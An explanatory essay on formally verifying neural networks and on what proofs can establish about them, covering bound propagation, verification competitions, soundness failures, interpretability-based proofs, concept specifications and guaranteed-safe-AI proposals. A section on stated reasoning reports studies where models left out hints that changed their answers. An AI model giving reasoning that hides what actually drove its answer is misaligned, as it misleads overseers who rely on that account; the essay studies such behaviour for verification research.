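The error rate among translations can understate the error rate among proved theorems, because mistranslated statements may be easier to prove. Suppose 10 of 100 translations are wrong, and a model proves 30 of the 90 right ones and 8 of the 10 wrong ones. Then 8 of the 38 proved theorems, or about 21%, don't match the original English. Measuring the error rate among proved statements would be more useful.

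Only some of the mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026 have formal proofs. When a result has been formalised, Lean checks the steps of the argument, and a mathematician can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript. For the other results, someone has to check the argument as well. Lean checks only what someone has translated into its language, so even in a formalised manuscript, a human still has to check claims in the introduction that the result is new or settles a famous question.

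In all these cases, the proof is about a mathematical statement that a network produced. Proofs about the network's own behaviour raise separate problems.

### Does stated reasoning describe the process?

Many chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer. This text makes claims about the problem, and readers usually also take it as an account of how the model reached its answer. Every step can be correct even if the model reached its answer another way, so checking the reasoning for errors, even with Lean, doesn't establish that it is faithful. A faithful account can also contain errors, since it may include the mistake that led the model to a wrong answer.

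One way to test faithfulness is to add something to the prompt that should influence the answer and then look for it in the reasoning. Suppose a model chooses option B on 5 of 100 questions, and on 45 when researchers add a note that a professor favours B. The note probably caused about 40 of those 45 answers. If the reasoning mentions the professor in only 10 cases, it leaves out an important cause in about 30.

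Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran experiments of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so these figures may no longer be typical, but the more recent Opus 4.6 similarly left out the reward for even numbers.

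Hints reveal what a model leaves out of its reasoning, but not whether it uses the steps it writes down. To test that, researchers can change a step and let the model continue. For example, to multiply 23 by 17, a model might write that 23 × 10 = 230 and 23 × 7 = 161. If someone changes 161 to 171 and the model then answers 401 instead of 391, the answer depends on the written step. If it still answers 391, the model may not have used the step, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. A better edit is one the model can't recognise as wrong, such as replacing one randomly chosen number with another in both the problem and the reasoning.

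Even if a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, that reasoning may omit other factors that affect the answer. Suppose a model recommends rejecting a loan and its explanation is that the applicant's income is too low. If the explanation is right, raising the income should change the recommendation. A researcher should also change details the explanation doesn't mention, such as the applicant's name or address. If changing only the name changes the recommendation, the explanation has left something out. Nobody can try every detail, so this test finds omissions more easily than it rules them out.

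Intervening on activations can help test whether a model's written reasoning describes how it reached a recommendation. If the model's state for "low income" affects the recommendation as the reasoning says, replacing it with the state for "high income" should change the recommendation even though the prompt stays the same. The result applies only to the way the model was run during the test. Experiments by Minegishi and colleagues show that a model can use different processes when it writes out its reasoning and when it answers immediately, so an explanation added after a quick answer may describe a process the model would have used only if it had written the reasoning first.

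## What can a mathematical proof about a network establish?

A proof can sometimes cover every possible name and address on a loan application, which is more than anyone could test individually. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) expresses this kind of fairness as a formula requiring that any two applications get the same decision if they differ only in details the bank must ignore.

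Most properties that people try to prove have the same form: for every input x that satisfies condition P, the output f(x) satisfies condition Q. The verification problem is to decide whether this statement is true for a given network, P and Q. In the loan example, x consists of two applications, and f runs the network on each.

The standard case is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. Suppose a network gives the picture x its highest score for class c. The network is robust at x if

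for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i: f_c(x′) > f_j(x′) for every j ≠ c

Here i runs over the pixels, and f_c is the score for class c. With ε = 0.05, all 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit can change at once, each becoming slightly lighter or darker. The property concerns only one image, so each image needs its own proof. The property also doesn't require the network's answer to be right. If the network mistakes a 7 for a 1, it may be possible to prove that it makes the same mistake on every version of the image that ε allows.

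### Bounds for every input at once

The small network for the pairs task contains a good example. To compare the first two objects, it calculates

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

which is the distance between x₁ and x₂. Suppose each input can be any number from 0 to 1, and we want to prove that the output is never above 1.5.

Bound propagation calculates limits layer by layer. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the other unit, so the output lies between 0 and 2. These limits are correct but too loose to prove the property. The true maximum is 1, since the two units are never positive at the same time. Bound propagation doesn't account for this because it bounds each unit separately.

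We can recover the bound of 1.5 by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit is 0 and the first is at most 1, so the output is at most 1. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the first unit is 0 and the second is at most 1, so the output is again at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the output never exceeds 1.5.

A branch-and-bound program automates this. It calculates bounds, and if they are too loose, it splits the problem and tries again on each part. It can also split the inputs. If we cut the square of possible inputs into four quarters, the same simple bounds give at most 1 in each quarter. But halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in a picture would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces, so splitting on units is usually better for large inputs.

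The strongest tools use tighter bounds as well. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. If we replace both units by their lines, we get

(x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, so this proves the exact maximum without any splitting. In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the actual functions build up, and the tools still have to split.

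A method is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property. Simple interval bounds are sound. Their upper bound of 2 is higher than necessary, but no output exceeds it. A method is complete if it settles every question given enough time. Interval bounds are not complete, because they can't determine whether the output stays below 1.5. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks. Once it has fixed whether each unit is on or off, the network is a linear function on the remaining inputs, and standard methods can find its exact maximum. If the property is false, branch and bound finds a counterexample, such as the input (1, 0), whose output of 1 refutes the claim that the output is at most 0.9.

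### How hard can the problem get?

A network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off units. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, have 300 units each, so each network has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. But the bounds often show that a unit stays on or stays off for the whole range of inputs, and a tool doesn't need to split on such a unit.

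Exponential growth is probably unavoidable in some cases. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, but finding one is as hard as a large family of problems that no known algorithm always solves quickly.

One member of that family is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula such as "(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)" true. ReLU units can check such a formula. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) outputs 1 when the first bracket is false and 0 when it is true. More units can rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. A method that could always verify such networks quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP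 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 100 test problems made from 3-SAT formulas of up to 100 variables. Three of the seven tools solved all of them, so a problem can be hard in the worst case without every instance being hard.

For ReLU networks the question is at least decidable, meaning that some program always answers it eventually. Bollig proves this by translating the network into logic. If z is what goes into a unit and y is what comes out, the unit becomes

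(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z)

The whole network becomes one long formula about sums and comparisons of real numbers, and algorithms can decide every formula of this kind. The translation doesn't work for networks that use exponentials, as transformers do in softmax. In 2023, Omri Isac and colleagues connected verification for such smooth functions to a decades-old open problem in logic. Bounds can still prove many properties of these networks, but nobody has shown that a complete method exists.

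Recurrent networks, which can read sequences of any length, are harder to verify. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the 1990s that such a network can carry out any computer program if its numbers have unlimited precision. A single number can then serve as an unlimited memory. For example, 0.101 can store the digits 1, 0, 1, and the network adds a digit d at the front by calculating (x + d)/10. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, so none can decide for every recurrent network whether some sequence leads to a given output. This argument doesn't apply to real hardware, which stores each number with a fixed number of digits. But 100 units with 32 bits each already have 2³²⁰⁰ possible states, which is too many to check. A more practical approach is to limit the length of the sequence, because a recurrent network that runs for 20 steps is equivalent to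 an ordinary network with 20 copies of its layers.

### What current tools can prove

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists 3,618 problems on 553 networks, the largest of which has 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, won in both 2025 and 2026. The table shows its results on some of the 2025 problems. "Settled" means that it found a proof or a counterexample.

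| Networks | Parameters | Numbers in the input | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small text classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
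| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet-16 is by far the largest network, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, yet α,β-CROWN ran out of time on more than a third of their problems, even though each pixel could change by only 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The people who set these problems had first removed the pictures that were easy to prove or refute, so the tool would do better on a random sample.

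Two networks that always give the same outputs can also differ in how hard they are to verify. ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its units can switch between on and off. α,β-CROWN settled only 78% of a set of problems made this way. A timeout may be due to how the network was written, and it isn't evidence that the property is false.

The competition also includes properties other than robustness. Kaulen and colleagues describe networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. One property for these networks is monotonicity, which means that the estimate must move in a fixed direction when certain inputs increase. In another set, one network generates a picture of a car at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The property is that the estimate stays close to the given distance.

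Language models are mostly missing from the table. Its text classifiers come from a benchmark about medical questions and people asking a chatbot whether it is a robot, but each verified network has a single hidden layer of 128 units. A separate language model first turns every sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof doesn't cover that step.

### When a proof is wrong

A verifier is a program, so it can have bugs. Two researchers built the verifier Vibecheck over two months with the help of Anthropic's Claude Code, and it came second in the 2026 competition. A good ranking is some evidence that a tool works, since the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards only 10 for a right one. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer, and a false proof loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample.

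To test soundness directly, the α,β-CROWN team designed 50 problems that all have hidden counterexamples. In 2025, NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs on these problems and CORA reported 18. Both tools earned points for these proofs under the main scoring rule, but all 30 counted as errors under a second rule, which accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its own team had made the test.

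Sampling cannot replace a sound verification method. SobolBox looks for high and low outputs by trying many inputs, and its author acknowledges that its positive results are not proofs. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 647 of the 1,080 text-classifier properties, so at most 433 can be true, but SobolBox reported that 795 were true.

Kaulen and colleagues want tools to eventually output proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean does in mathematics. That would protect against bugs in the search for a proof, but not against a mismatch between the network in the proof and the one that runs.

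### The network in the proof and the network that runs

Verifiers often treat a network's numbers as real numbers, but computers round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because there isn't room for the last digit. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different chips may add the same numbers in different orders and so can get different results, which a proof about real numbers does not cover.

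Such errors are usually tiny, but they matter near the boundary between two answers, and someone can search for them. In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard published a method that found misclassified pictures within ranges that a complete verifier had certified as robust.

The same difficulty affects counterexamples. In 2025, the competition's organisers found that some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another. The 2026 rules therefore run every counterexample in one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. The organisers call this a compromise and accept that borderline cases still depend on the implementation. A verifier can also account for rounding itself. PyRAT's developers claim that it does so on CPUs, though not on GPUs.

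File formats are another weak point. Most verifiers read networks in a format called ONNX and properties in a language called VNN-LIB. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that ONNX has no formal semantics, meaning no mathematical definition of which function a file represents. The first version of VNN-LIB had no formal semantics either, and users couldn't state whether a number was a real number or a 32-bit one. Two tools could therefore prove different statements from the same pair of files.

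The new version has a formal grammar, explicit number types and a definition of what each query means. ONNX changes regularly, so the definition refers instead to a "network theory", a list of what any file format has to supply, including the number types, the arithmetic operations and the function that each model file computes. Roy and colleagues used the proof assistant Agda to check that their standard is consistent.

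This is a clear improvement, but the gap is now in the network theory for ONNX, which someone still has to write. A working group began defining part of the format in 2024 but had announced no release date by 2026. Even with that theory, a proof would apply to a running system only if the software and hardware compute the function in the definition.

Sometimes the network in the proof isn't the one people use. The first version of VNN-LIB allowed only one network per query, so researchers merged several networks into one before verifying them. For a database index that used a tree of small networks, the people who set the problem trained a single larger network to replace the tree, so a proof about the larger network doesn't apply to the tree.

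VNN-LIB 2.0 also lets a query refer to hidden layers. For the pairs network, a researcher could use a verifier to check whether, for all inputs between 0 and 1, the first two hidden units are equal exactly when x₁ and x₂ are equal. Like any proof of this kind, a proof of that property would establish a correlation without exceptions, whatever the researcher called the hidden variable.

### Shorter proofs from an interpretation

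Branch and bound doesn't require anyone to understand the network, but understanding it can make a proof shorter. Suppose x₁ and x₂ in the distance example are whole numbers from 0 to 63. Checking every pair takes 4,096 runs, but someone who has noticed that the two units are never on at the same time needs only two cases.

Jason Gross and colleagues applied this idea to small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). In their main example, a model with a single attention head reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. Running the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves exactly how accurate it is. Their models averaged about 99.9% accuracy.

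The researchers found from the weights that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. To turn this into a proof, they sorted the inputs into groups, for example by the largest number and the next largest. For each group, they used the weights to calculate the least attention the largest number could get and the most that the other numbers could push the output towards a wrong answer. If the right answer still scores highest in this worst case, the network is correct on every input in the group.

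One proof of this kind guaranteed about 98% accuracy and took several thousand times less computation than running the model on every input. A shorter proof, which relied on a simpler description of the weights, guaranteed only about 83%. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of building a proof on models trained from 151 random seeds. Writing shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more faithful interpretations led to tighter guarantees.

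The guarantees get weaker because an interpretation never describes the weights perfectly, and a proof has to assume that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. A hundred errors of size 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 1, but to 10 in the worst case. Gross and colleagues consider the accumulation of these patternless errors a major obstacle to scaling up the method.

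In these proofs, a wrong interpretation can't produce a false guarantee. If someone wrongly believed that the head attends to smaller numbers, the calculation from the real weights would guarantee only a very low accuracy. A high guarantee that takes little computation is therefore evidence that the interpretation describes something real about how the weights produce the answers. Both qualities are necessary, because running the network on every input gives the tightest guarantee without any interpretation, and the uninformative guarantee that accuracy is at least 0% has the shortest proof.

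Proof length also gives a principled reason to reject the contrived alignment maps that can match a network to almost any algorithm. A map that works like a lookup table handles inputs one at a time, so a proof based on it would probably be about as long as one that runs the network on every input.

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later used such proofs to compare explanations of how networks combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, and so 14,400 pairs. Two explanations from earlier research did not lead to useful guarantees. A new explanation led to a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time it takes to run every pair. For the other networks, the explanation may be wrong or incomplete, or the bounds may have been too loose.

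Also in 2024, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues studied networks that add numbers as on a clock face. The hard part was a layer of ReLU units that earlier explanations had treated as a black box. They found that each unit contributes roughly one thin rectangle to the area under a curve, so the layer approximates an integral. This let them bound the layer's behaviour without running it on every pair of inputs.

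A short proof does not establish what the network's states represent. In the model that finds the largest number, the proof depends on which inputs get more attention, not on whether they stand for quantities, dates or places in a queue. Another interpretation might also lead to an equally short proof. Researchers can state the guarantee only because each of these tasks has a correct answer that a line of code can calculate.

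## Can a property stated in human concepts be formally verified?

Suppose we want to prove that a self-driving car brakes whenever a stop sign is in view. The verifier works with pixel values, so we would need a formula over pixels that defines when a picture contains a stop sign. It would have to cover signs at every distance and angle, including faded ones and ones behind a branch. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who could write such a formula wouldn't need to train a network to detect the signs.

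A property stated in human concepts is easier to verify when the network's inputs already measure the quantities those concepts describe. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, whose five inputs are distances, angles and speeds. If another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that there is no conflict. Engineers can write "directly ahead" and "approaching" as limits on the inputs.

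### From metres to network inputs

People state properties in metres or in yes-or-no answers, but the verifier handles only lists of numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap, and they divide the proof into three steps to deal with it. Imagine that the car's network receives the distance to the sign instead of a picture. One program divides the distance in metres by 100, and another turns the network's output, a number from 0 to 1, into braking force. The proof then goes as follows:

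1. For every input from 0 to 0.3, the network outputs at least 0.5.
2. So whenever the sign is at most 30 metres away, the car brakes with at least half its force.
3. So a car that is 30 metres away and travelling at 10 metres per second stops before the sign. If half force slows it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres.

An ordinary verifier proves only the first step. If a programmer changed the 100 to 50, that proof would still be correct, but it would cover only the last 15 metres.

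Yes-or-no inputs cause another difficulty. If 0 stands for "no" and 1 for "yes", the verifier can check each combination of inputs separately, but ten such inputs have 1,024 combinations. The usual shortcut is to allow every number from 0 to 1. A proof over that range also covers 0 and 1, but the attempt may fail because of a meaningless value such as 0.97.

Two recent tools translate specifications automatically. Vehicle lets users write properties in terms of the original problem and can pass the results to the proof assistant Agda for use in proofs about the larger system. CAISAR, which Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) describe in *The CAISAR Platform*, translates specifications for nine verification tools. Its specifications can include calculations made before or after a network runs and properties that involve several networks.

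These tools need someone to define the translation. This is easy for quantities measured in metres, but nobody can write a function that turns "a street with a stop sign" into all the pictures a camera might take of one. One problem in the verification competition avoids this by using a network to generate pictures of cars, so its proofs cover only pictures that network can produce.

### A second network as the definition

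Xie and colleagues suggest training a second network, g, to recognise stop signs and using its answer as the definition. If f is the network that drives the car, the property becomes:

for every picture x: if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "slow down"

A verifier can treat f and g as one larger network, so existing tools need only small changes.

Their experiments used a simpler property, that whenever g detects a particular class of picture, f outputs that class. They proved it in every case for ten kinds of German traffic sign, with five pairs of small networks for each. For handwritten digits, they found counterexamples in every case but one, where the tool ran out of time.

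They think the traffic-sign networks passed because the pictures had been shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. But the property would also hold if g never answered "yes", because then no picture could violate it. Anyone who uses this method should therefore also have the verifier find a picture for which g answers "yes".

Another problem is that a search through all possible pictures often returns random noise as a counterexample. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the inputs a network will encounter in use usually have no precise mathematical definition. Xie and colleagues approximated one with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it, usually more accurately if the picture resembles its training data. They required the property to hold only for pictures that the autoencoder rebuilds well. The counterexamples then looked much more like digits, but the definition of an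 "ordinary picture" now also depends on a network.

### Who checks the second network?

If g defines what a stop sign is, then g needs to be checked too. If a third network checks g, that network also needs a check, and so on. In practice, people stop this regress by testing g on pictures they have labelled themselves.

The proof then lets us draw conclusions about f from a test of g. If f slows down whenever g outputs "yes", f can miss a sign only when g misses it too. If g recognises all 3,000 signs in a random test, we can be 95% confident that g, and therefore f, misses fewer than about 1 in 1,000 signs of that kind.

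One could also test f directly on the same 3,000 signs. The proof is more useful if the manufacturer retrains f every month, because each new proof can rely on the same test of g. But to pass, f also has to slow down for g's false alarms, such as a red balloon that g mistakes for a stop sign.

Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data than f, preferably with a different design. If both networks miss signs with stickers on them, the proof may succeed even though the car doesn't stop for them. If only f misses them, the verifier can return such a sign as a counterexample.

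An easier way to use g is to install it in the car and have the car slow down whenever either network detects a sign. The property is then true without a verifier. If each network misses 1 sign in 100 and the misses are independent, both miss only 1 in 10,000. If g instead misses half of the signs that f misses, both miss 1 in 200. An imperfect second network can therefore reduce the risk, though it doesn't end the regress. How much it helps depends on how many mistakes the networks share, which people have to measure with labelled pictures.

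### Concepts from a vision-language model

Training a new network for every concept takes a lot of work. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* by taking concepts from CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and captions into vectors (lists of numbers). CLIP is trained to give a picture and its caption vectors that point in similar directions. The researchers averaged CLIP's vectors for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" to find a direction for "metallic". The cosine similarity between that direction and a picture's vector measures how strongly the picture shows the concept.

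Their properties compare two concepts. For example, if a network answers "truck", then "wheels" should be stronger than "ears". They tested such properties on a ten-class version of the image classifier ResNet18. Its activations aren't in CLIP's space, so they fitted an affine map between the two, which explained 79% of the variation on new pictures. The verifier had to analyse only this map and the classifier's last layer, which are simple enough that each property took at most a few seconds.

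Mangal and colleagues first tested the concept directions on labelled pictures. For trucks, relevant concepts usually scored higher than irrelevant ones, except in comparisons that involved "text". They then tried to prove the properties for a box of activations for each class, which covered everything between the lowest and highest value of each of the 512 numbers. Such a box contains many combinations of values that no real picture produces, and the properties usually failed somewhere inside it. Smaller boxes had smaller violations. Three boxes had none, but only because each contained a single input.

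They acknowledge that the proofs are sound only relative to the concept directions. The stop sign example has a more serious problem, because the concept's strength is computed from the driving network's own activations. If the network's early layers miss a faded sign, the strength of "stop sign" will also be low, so the rule "if 'stop sign' is strong, brake" holds for that picture even though the car drives on.

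In a similar case from the experiment, ResNet18 misclassified a plane as a ship. CLIP classified the picture itself correctly, but classified ResNet18's translated activations as a ship. The translated activations therefore help show what ResNet18's activations represent, but they can't define what is in the picture. CLIP's output for the picture itself would be a better definition, but the verifier would then have to analyse CLIP's whole image encoder as well as the classifier.

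Later work uses concepts in less demanding ways. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) uses the same kind of concept scores to find faults in a network and monitor it while it runs. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2025) proposes looking for violations of concept-based properties to make networks more robust.

### Every way of asking the same question

Some laws would require a chatbot to say that it isn't human when a user asks. A proof that it always recognises the question would have to cover "Are you a robot?", "Am I speaking with a person?" and countless other wordings.

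A verifier can prove that a text classifier gives the same answer throughout a region around a sentence's vector. But most vectors don't correspond to any sentence, whereas any combination of allowed pixel values is a picture. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) found that small regions were easier to verify but contained few or no other sentences.

They therefore built regions from paraphrases by generating variations of a sentence, turning them into vectors and drawing a box around the vectors. Rotating the box can make it fit better. If three paraphrases lie at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), an upright box around them has an area of 4 and includes (0, 2), which may belong to a different question. A box rotated by 45 degrees can be as thin as the line through the three points, which excludes (0, 2). The paraphrase regions were easier to verify and covered new sentences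 better than regions of a fixed shape around single sentences. Both their size and their shape contributed to the improvement.

A box can still contain sentences that don't have the intended meaning. Casadio and colleagues used the language model Vicuna to rephrase a message in which a user says they like chatting to humans and asks, "are you one?" Vicuna produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about whether the chatbot is human. If that sentence's vector lies in a verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will wrongly treat it as one.

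Casadio and colleagues recommend measuring how often this happens and reporting the rate alongside the share of regions verified. This is sensible, but people or another model have to judge which sentences are real paraphrases. The proof covers the region, but the evidence linking that region to the question comes only from a sample of sentences.

### Is checking an interpretation NP-hard?

Young (2025) argues in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* that an AI system faces a computational barrier to verifying that it has understood its instructions. In Young's example, a system must be helpful, be honest and protect privacy, and each term has two senses. "Helpful" may mean doing what users request or serving their best interests. "Honest" may mean not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions. "Privacy" may mean not sharing data or not recording conversations.

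Two constraints link these senses. Doing what users request rules out "not recording", because the system needs the earlier conversation. Correcting misconceptions is compatible only with the "best interests" sense, because users may not want the correction. Five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints.

Young's formal problem is to decide whether at least one combination of senses satisfies all the constraints. This is 3-SAT with the true and false values renamed as senses, so it is NP-complete, like the verification of ReLU networks. The proof is sound, but it doesn't model a network or the world, and it takes the terms, their senses and the constraints as given. A consistent reading might still be the wrong one, and the system might not follow it.

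If the designers specify which senses they intended, checking those senses against the constraints is easy. Finding a consistent combination when nobody has chosen one is harder, but it may be hard only in the worst case. Twenty terms with two senses each give about a million combinations, which a computer can check quickly. A system can respond quickly to rules that have been completely verified if the list is short or someone checked it before the system went into use. Young's suggestion that a system that responds quickly to complex rules can't have verified them completely therefore doesn't follow in those cases.

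Young replies that safety depends on the worst case because attackers look for it. This is a reasonable concern if users can add instructions that interact with the rules, but an attacker doesn't normally write the rules. Either way, Young gives useful advice to keep rules separate where possible and to write them so that each conclusion follows directly from earlier ones, without a search through every combination.

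Young also asks whether all the consistent readings agree on the terms that matter for safety, a question closer to what people care about. In the example they don't, because "privacy" has a different sense in different readings. Young conjectures that this problem is harder still.

### Starting the proof after perception

A different approach takes a network's description of the scene as given and verifies only whether conclusions follow from it. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) applies this to radiology reports. A model writes findings and a diagnosis from a scan. Another program translates the findings into logical statements, and the solver Z3 checks whether the diagnosis follows from them under a set of medical rules. GPT-5.2 drafted the rules from clinical guidelines, and clinicians corrected them. The check can catch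 a diagnosis that the findings don't support. But if the model wrongly reports an enlarged heart, a diagnosis based on that finding can still pass.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend a similar division for cars and robots. Neider co-wrote both this paper and the stop-sign proposal. In their design, a network turns camera images into an explicit list of objects, positions and relations, and engineers verify the parts of the system that use the list. The network has to report how certain its output is and output "unknown" when it can't determine something. If a monitor detects a problem, a simpler, verified controller takes over.

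In the stop sign example, engineers could prove that the car brakes whenever the list contains a sign within 30 metres, and that it slows down when the network outputs "unknown". Neither rule helps if the network wrongly outputs "no sign" with high confidence. Zheng and colleagues accept that the connection between observations and symbols is often incomplete in open environments, and that better perception alone can't remove this uncertainty.

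### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components for guaranteeing the safety of much more capable systems. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm. The paper mainly argues that tests can't cover everything a very capable system might do, and that people should expect the kind of quantitative assurance they already demand in other safety-critical engineering.

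Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that formal proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has accurate enough models of the things people worry about most. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would require a detailed model of the human body and precise measurements of its initial state.

Even a small chance that the world model is wrong can greatly weaken a proof's guarantee. Suppose a proof limits the probability of a serious accident to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. Without more information about that case, we can only conclude that the overall probability of an accident is at most about 1%.

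Supporters can reply that a world model may be cautious instead of exact. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the proposal, and other colleagues developed a version of this idea in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They consider many theories of the world and use those that are both plausible and pessimistic to bound the probability of harm. If two plausible theories put the risk of an action at 0.1% and a third puts it at 30%, the system would reject the action. This addresses uncertainty about which theory is right only if the true theory is among those considered, and someone still has to supply the safety specification.

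I think the supporters have a good case when the system is a car or a factory robot. Engineers can state many important properties as distances, speeds and forces, and leave a margin for errors in the model. Social harms are much harder to specify and model. Verifying a rule against manipulating voters would require a definition that separates manipulation from persuasion, and a model of how millions of people will react to what they read. A network could serve as the definition, but then people would have to test it on labelled examples, and they often disagree about what counts as manipulation.
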